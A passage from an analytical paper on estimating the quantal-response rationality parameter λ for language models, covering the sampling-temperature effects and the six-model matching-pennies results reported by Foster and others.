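Even in favourable conditions, λ mixes several quantities. Suppose a prompt describes two actions, one of which earns Δ dollars more than the other on average. Raters judge a reply only by the action it chooses, with consistency b per dollar, and the reference model already responds to money with a rationality parameter of λ_μ. For small Δ, training then shifts the log-odds by about bΔ/(4τ), as before. Adding the reference's own response and dividing by T gives

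λ ≈ (λ_μ + b/(4τ))/T.

Choices alone still can't separate τ from b, and a model with no preference training could produce the same λ through λ_μ. Someone who knew T, λ_μ and b could solve for τ, but would probably have access to the developer's records anyway.

The formula makes one prediction that an outsider can test. Doubling T should halve λ.

In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) varied the sampling temperature T of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The model had to say which of two boxes a coloured ball came from, given each box's contents and its probability of being chosen. It answered 400 versions of the problem, 20 times each at every temperature. A correct guess was worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The fitted λ was infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1.

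The formula predicts that λ would halve from 13.25 to 6.6 when T doubles from 0.5 to 1, but λ fell by less than that. When one box has a 55% chance of being right, the fitted curves show the model choosing it 93% of the time at T = 0.5 and 86% at T = 1. If halving T exactly doubled λ, the T = 1 estimate would imply 97% at T = 0.5.

But the estimates are too imprecise to reject halving. The appendix gives regression coefficients, which are twice λ, of 26.49 (standard error 10.23) and 17.86 (standard error 5.44), a ratio of 1.48. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is within one standard error of both 2, which would mean that λ halved, and 1, which would mean that T had no effect.

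The prompt also gives a reason to expect something other than halving. Huang and colleagues derive the link between λ and 1/T by assuming that the model's logits are proportional to expected payoffs, but they asked the model to write out a calculation before answering. If that calculation ends in "the right box is more likely", the final letter may be nearly certain at any ordinary temperature. Much of the variation would then come from differences between calculations, and dividing token logits by T need not change the rate of arithmetic errors in proportion. The task also has no opponent, so its λ describes a quantal response, not an equilibrium.

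### Six models in matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a lopsided version of matching pennies. Three were open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three were commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The row player chooses top or bottom and the column player left or right. With prizes in multiples of a base amount, each cell gives the row player's prize first:

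| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and the base amount to $10, $100 and $1,000. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses top with probability 1/2 for every k, and the column player chooses left with probability 1/k.

The prompt listed the earnings for every outcome and described the opponent only as "another participant". It contained no mention of equilibrium, no request for a random choice and no instruction to maximize earnings. Nobody received any money. The models made each decision in a new conversation. Foster used neutral letters for the actions and varied both the letters and their order, which made 12 versions of each prompt. The open-weight models answered each version 40 times and the commercial ones 10 times.

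These are the choices that the models made after reasoning in writing, averaged over the base amounts:

| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Haiku | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
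| Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

All six models strongly show the own-prize effect seen in people. Foster measured it as the slope of the share choosing top against log k. Nash equilibrium predicts a slope of zero, but the measured slopes were between 0.33 and 0.36. A slope of 0.35 means raising k from 2 to 8 adds about 49 percentage points to the share choosing top. When the open-weight models had to answer immediately with a single letter, the slope was 0.34 for Gemma 4, 0.12 for Qwen3.8 and 0.03 for Nemotron, the last two statistically indistinguishable from zero.

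At k = 8, 96% of the people in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt also chose top. The resemblance may partly reflect recall of that experiment, at least for Gemini, which named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as row player when the base amount was $100 and k = 4.

The models also mixed very little, which the averages don't show. At k = 2 they chose top about half the time, as in the equilibrium, but this was because they nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had listed each action first equally often. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 answered top all 40 times on 65 of 72 row prompts.

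Foster read a sample of the written reasoning. In all 16 Gemma 4 replies, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, it noted that equilibrium play meant flipping a coin, then chose top because it had "to pick one". Haiku's column choices are the closest in the table to equilibrium, but in the sample they came from two arguments. When Haiku chose right, it picked the action with the larger equilibrium probability, and when it chose left, it treated the two actions as equally good and broke the tie by the players' joint earnings.

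### Fitting λ to these choices

Foster doesn't estimate λ, but the published shares are enough to attempt an estimate. In the logit equilibrium at k = 8 with the same λ for both players, top is chosen at most about 85% of the time for any λ. All six models chose it at least 95% of the time, so no λ fits them. No λ would fit the people in the 2001 experiment either, if they cared only about how much money they made on average.

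The payoff method, which takes the other side's choices as given, always returns a number. As column player, Luna chose left 23.1% of the time at k = 8. Against that opponent, top earns 8 × 0.231 − 1 = 0.85 base amounts more than bottom. Luna's log-odds of choosing top were 3.66, so λ is 3.66/0.85, or 4.3 per base amount. The same calculation for two models gives:

| Model and role | λ at k = 4 | λ at k = 8 |
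|---|---|---|
| Haiku, row | −19 | 8.8 |
| Haiku, column | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Luna, row | 11 | 4.3 |
| Luna, column | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The negative value arises because Haiku as row player almost never chose bottom at k = 4, although bottom was the better action given that Haiku as column player chose left less than a quarter of the time. If λ could not be negative, it would be zero there. So the same model, with nearly the same prompt, looks indifferent to payoffs in one case and highly responsive to them in another.

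These figures assume that each model plays against a copy of itself and correctly predicts how the copy plays. Gemini's reasoning contradicts that assumption. In the sampled replies that chose top, Gemini as row player predicted that the opponent would choose left often enough to make top worthwhile. As column player, it predicted that the opponent would go for the large prize, and it always chose right. The predictions from the two roles are incompatible, and fitting λ would treat that inconsistency as a degree of rationality.

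Payoff units matter here as they did for people. A tenfold increase in the base amount changed no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points, so λ measured per dollar would be roughly inversely proportional to the stakes. Measuring λ per base amount avoids this, but comparing it with human estimates still isn't meaningful, because the people played for money and the models only read about it.

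Recording errors can also distort λ. If software enters a default move whenever a model runs out of space before answering, the fitted λ partly reflects those defaults. Foster excluded such replies and collected new ones. This mattered because Qwen3.8 failed to finish 285 of 3,024 replies at the original length limit, nearly all at k = 4 and k = 8, so Foster doubled the limit.

### Sampling temperature in the same game

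The single-letter answers test rescaling more cleanly than the box problem does, because they involve no written calculation that T could disturb. Foster ran Gemma 4 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5 with no other restriction on sampling. If λ were proportional to 1/T, it would fall to a sixth of its starting value over that range.

As column player at k = 8, Gemma 4 chose left 28.1% of the time at T = 0.25 and 31.7% at T = 1.5. The λ estimated by the payoff method falls from 1.0 to 0.83 per base amount. The software divided every logit by T, but on most prompts the model favoured one move so strongly that the average over prompts hardly changed. That average depended mainly on the number of prompts on which the model favoured left.

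For Qwen3.8 and Nemotron, the best-fitting λ as column player at k = 8 is zero at every temperature tested. Both models chose left more than half the time, even though right paid more because they usually chose top as row player. Lowering Qwen3.8's temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.25 raised its share of first-listed choices from 59% to 65% and its share of left from 52% to 57%. The lower temperature strengthened tendencies already in the logits, including those unrelated to payoffs. In this respect, the order of the options acts like the reference in the equilibrium formula, adding a fixed bonus that T rescales along with everything else.

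A fitted λ can therefore summarize how often a model chose each action in one game, under one set of prompts and one sampling temperature. Because the estimate can change so much when only the player's role changes, it is weak evidence about the model in general and even weaker evidence about τ.

### Training equilibrium and play in a described game

A model could be exactly at its training equilibrium and still play matching pennies badly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that chooses top to one that chooses bottom, the reference splits evenly between the two, and τ is 0.05. The two-answer formula then gives top a probability of 88%, and an opponent who knows this will always play right. The training equilibrium protects the model against rival answers that raters might like better, but not against the opponent described in the prompt. That opponent's payoffs matter only to the extent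 that they affect raters or the reference.

Raters would also struggle to reward good mixing even if they wanted to, because they compare one reply with another, and unpredictability is a property of many replies. A rater who sees "I choose top" can't tell whether the model gives that reply half the time or always.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama-3.1 before and after several kinds of further training. The models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew their move probabilities and chose the best counter. A model that chose each move with equal probability would be expected to win as often as it lost. For the 70-billion-parameter model, losses exceeded wins by 15 percentage points before further training, 21 after training on example answers, 34 in a version trained with DPO and 50 in Meta's own instruction-tuned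 version. The experiment shows that training on preferences can accompany more predictable play, but it doesn't test the regularized equilibrium directly because none of these versions came from a preference game.

Foster told the models what probabilities to use, to test whether they could carry out a mixture separately from whether they could choose one. When the two probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models almost always took the more likely action. Haiku and Gemini did so every time, even when told to choose the other action a third of the time.

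A random-number tool largely fixed this, reducing the average error across nine prescribed probabilities from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce.

In matching pennies, the tool helped only the models that used it. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision, and its response to its own prize fell from 0.33 to 0.02. Gemma 4 drew one in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and its response stayed at 0.35. Fitting λ with and without the tool would suggest that Haiku itself had changed, although its weights were the same. With the tool, raters can also judge a single reply by whether it shows that the model drew a number and followed it.
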